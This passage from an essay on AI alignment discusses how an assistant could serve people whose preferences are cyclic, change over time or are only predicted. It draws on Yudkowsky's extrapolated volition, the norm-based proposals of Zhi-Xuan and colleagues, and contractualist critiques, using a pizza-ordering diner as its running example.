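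The pizza cycle is even less like the diamond case, since there may be no fact that would settle which slice the diner wants. Arbital's fallback to simpler help depends on noticing that the diner's answer varies with the explanation, and a delegate that only predicts the conversation must choose which explanations to try. If it imagines telling the diner only about the lost penny, it may correctly predict that the diner would agree to a ranking. In a real conversation, the diner could ask what is wrong with wanting crunch in one comparison and juiciness in the next.

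Yudkowsky told human helpers to go no further than a friend would readily agree to, and added that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a man's volition while the man protests. Even an accurate prediction that someone would agree is evidence of what they would say. Actually agreeing also gives permission, which the person can attach conditions to or withdraw. The diner can't withdraw an agreement that the delegate has only predicted.

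A delegate sometimes has to act on a prediction of what the diner would want. If the kitchen has found glass in the mushrooms and the diner can't be reached, the delegate can safely predict that the diner would want something else. The delegate can explain the change later, and the diner can object. Predicting that the diner would agree to rank pineapple first permanently is much riskier, because the delegate would have less reason to ask again and might never discover the error.

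The 2004 design already gave more weight to predicted warnings than to predicted instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's far wiser future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, predicted regret could justify delaying a step that the diner would find hard to reverse, such as cancelling a standing order, but it wouldn't justify giving the diner a new ranking.

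Extrapolation can also produce someone whose advice the actual person has reason to fear. A commenter on the Arbital article recalls an objection to theories of ideal advisers, that a perfected self might find the actual person's life so hopeless by comparison that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills the person could gain with enough time and resources. That would keep the adviser closer to the person, but a designer would still have to decide how much time and which resources to allow.

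### Which self to serve

Designers can also impose an ideal when a person's preferences are inconsistent over time. A diner may plan on Monday to eat salad all week, then order a large pizza on Thursday. Many designers would follow Monday's plan because it seems wiser. Arbital lists greater self-control among the improvements that extrapolation might make to a person, but notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others.

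Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish several ways in which preferences change. Some changes come from learning, as when the diner finds out that the salad contains an ingredient they dislike. An assistant can follow the better-informed preference in such cases. Other changes make a person different without making them better informed. Their preferences may drift, they may take up an art in order to appreciate it, or they may adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. An assistant that always served current preferences might shift or manipulate them, but there is no agreed test for which shifts are legitimate.

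Another proposal is to treat a person as a series of selves and add up their preferences. The weights then have to come from somewhere. In Sugden's wine example, the arrival of traders raised the consumers' later utility by about 0.13 and lowered their earlier utility by about 0.14. Suppose a designer gives the earlier self a weight of *w* and the later self 1 − *w*. The traders help on balance if

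0.131(1 − *w*) > 0.144*w*,

which means that *w* must be below about 0.48. A designer who counts the later self slightly more will welcome the traders, while one who counts both equally will want to keep them out. The calculation also assumes that a unit of utility means the same to both selves, which nothing in the consumers' choices establishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this approach ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

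Designers can easily settle such questions by their own ideals, as the most patient participants in Cologne did when they imposed more patience on strangers. But siding with the long-run self isn't always projection, because people have ideals about themselves. Yudkowsky imagines a man who has decided to kill an enemy out of hatred, but who believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to be free of it. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of the man's volition because the man himself wishes to be better. If a diner says on Thursday that they wish they had kept to the salad, a delegate has some reason to side with Monday's plan. If they say instead that the plan was joyless and they are glad to be rid of it, a designer who insists on salad is enforcing the designer's idea of a good life.

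### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences can't be the final target for an AI assistant, because they are often incomplete, change over time, and depend on deeper values. They propose that it follow the norms of its role instead. In their view, a good assistant doesn't claim to be sure what a person wants or assume that a preference in one context holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person choose well without taking a view on which option is best. It respects values that may matter more than an immediate request, and it refuses to harm other people.

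These norms would forbid much of the repair. An assistant that recognises the diner's choice as hard wouldn't pretend to have found the right ranking, and it would treat a vegetarian's conviction as more than just another taste. The proposal deals less fully with cyclic preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries, people will usually weigh their values in a way that a single score can represent. The pizza diner doesn't, even in a very narrow context, so an assistant would need the norms there too.

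Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate AI answers in training often judge whether an answer meets criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than report what they personally want. The developers who choose those criteria are therefore already setting norms. A developer who thinks a good assistant should correct people's inconsistencies could add that to the criteria. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants would probably welcome this, but the assistant would also correct people who break rules of consistency intentionally, as many did in the study by Herweg and colleagues.

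Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its norms, on terms that each can accept as fair. When real negotiation is impractical, they would allow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes that an AI with limited time and information use less demanding methods to approximate the agreement people would reach. Both proposals raise the problem of predicted agreement again, now for large groups whose members may never learn what they supposedly accepted.

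Critics also doubt that agreement would produce good norms. *Position* (2026) objects that if the parties hold bad values, a negotiation may endorse them. It would first set minimum standards that are not open to negotiation, and acknowledges that these would exclude a vast range of preferences that people actually have. But someone has to choose those standards, and *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that not even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists agree on a list of values.

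These disputes matter most when an assistant's actions affect other people. When only the user is affected, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little loss if people can't agree, because each can use a system that follows their own goals. Diners choosing toppings, for example, don't need to agree on whether circular preferences are a fault, as long as each can tell their own assistant whether to correct theirs.
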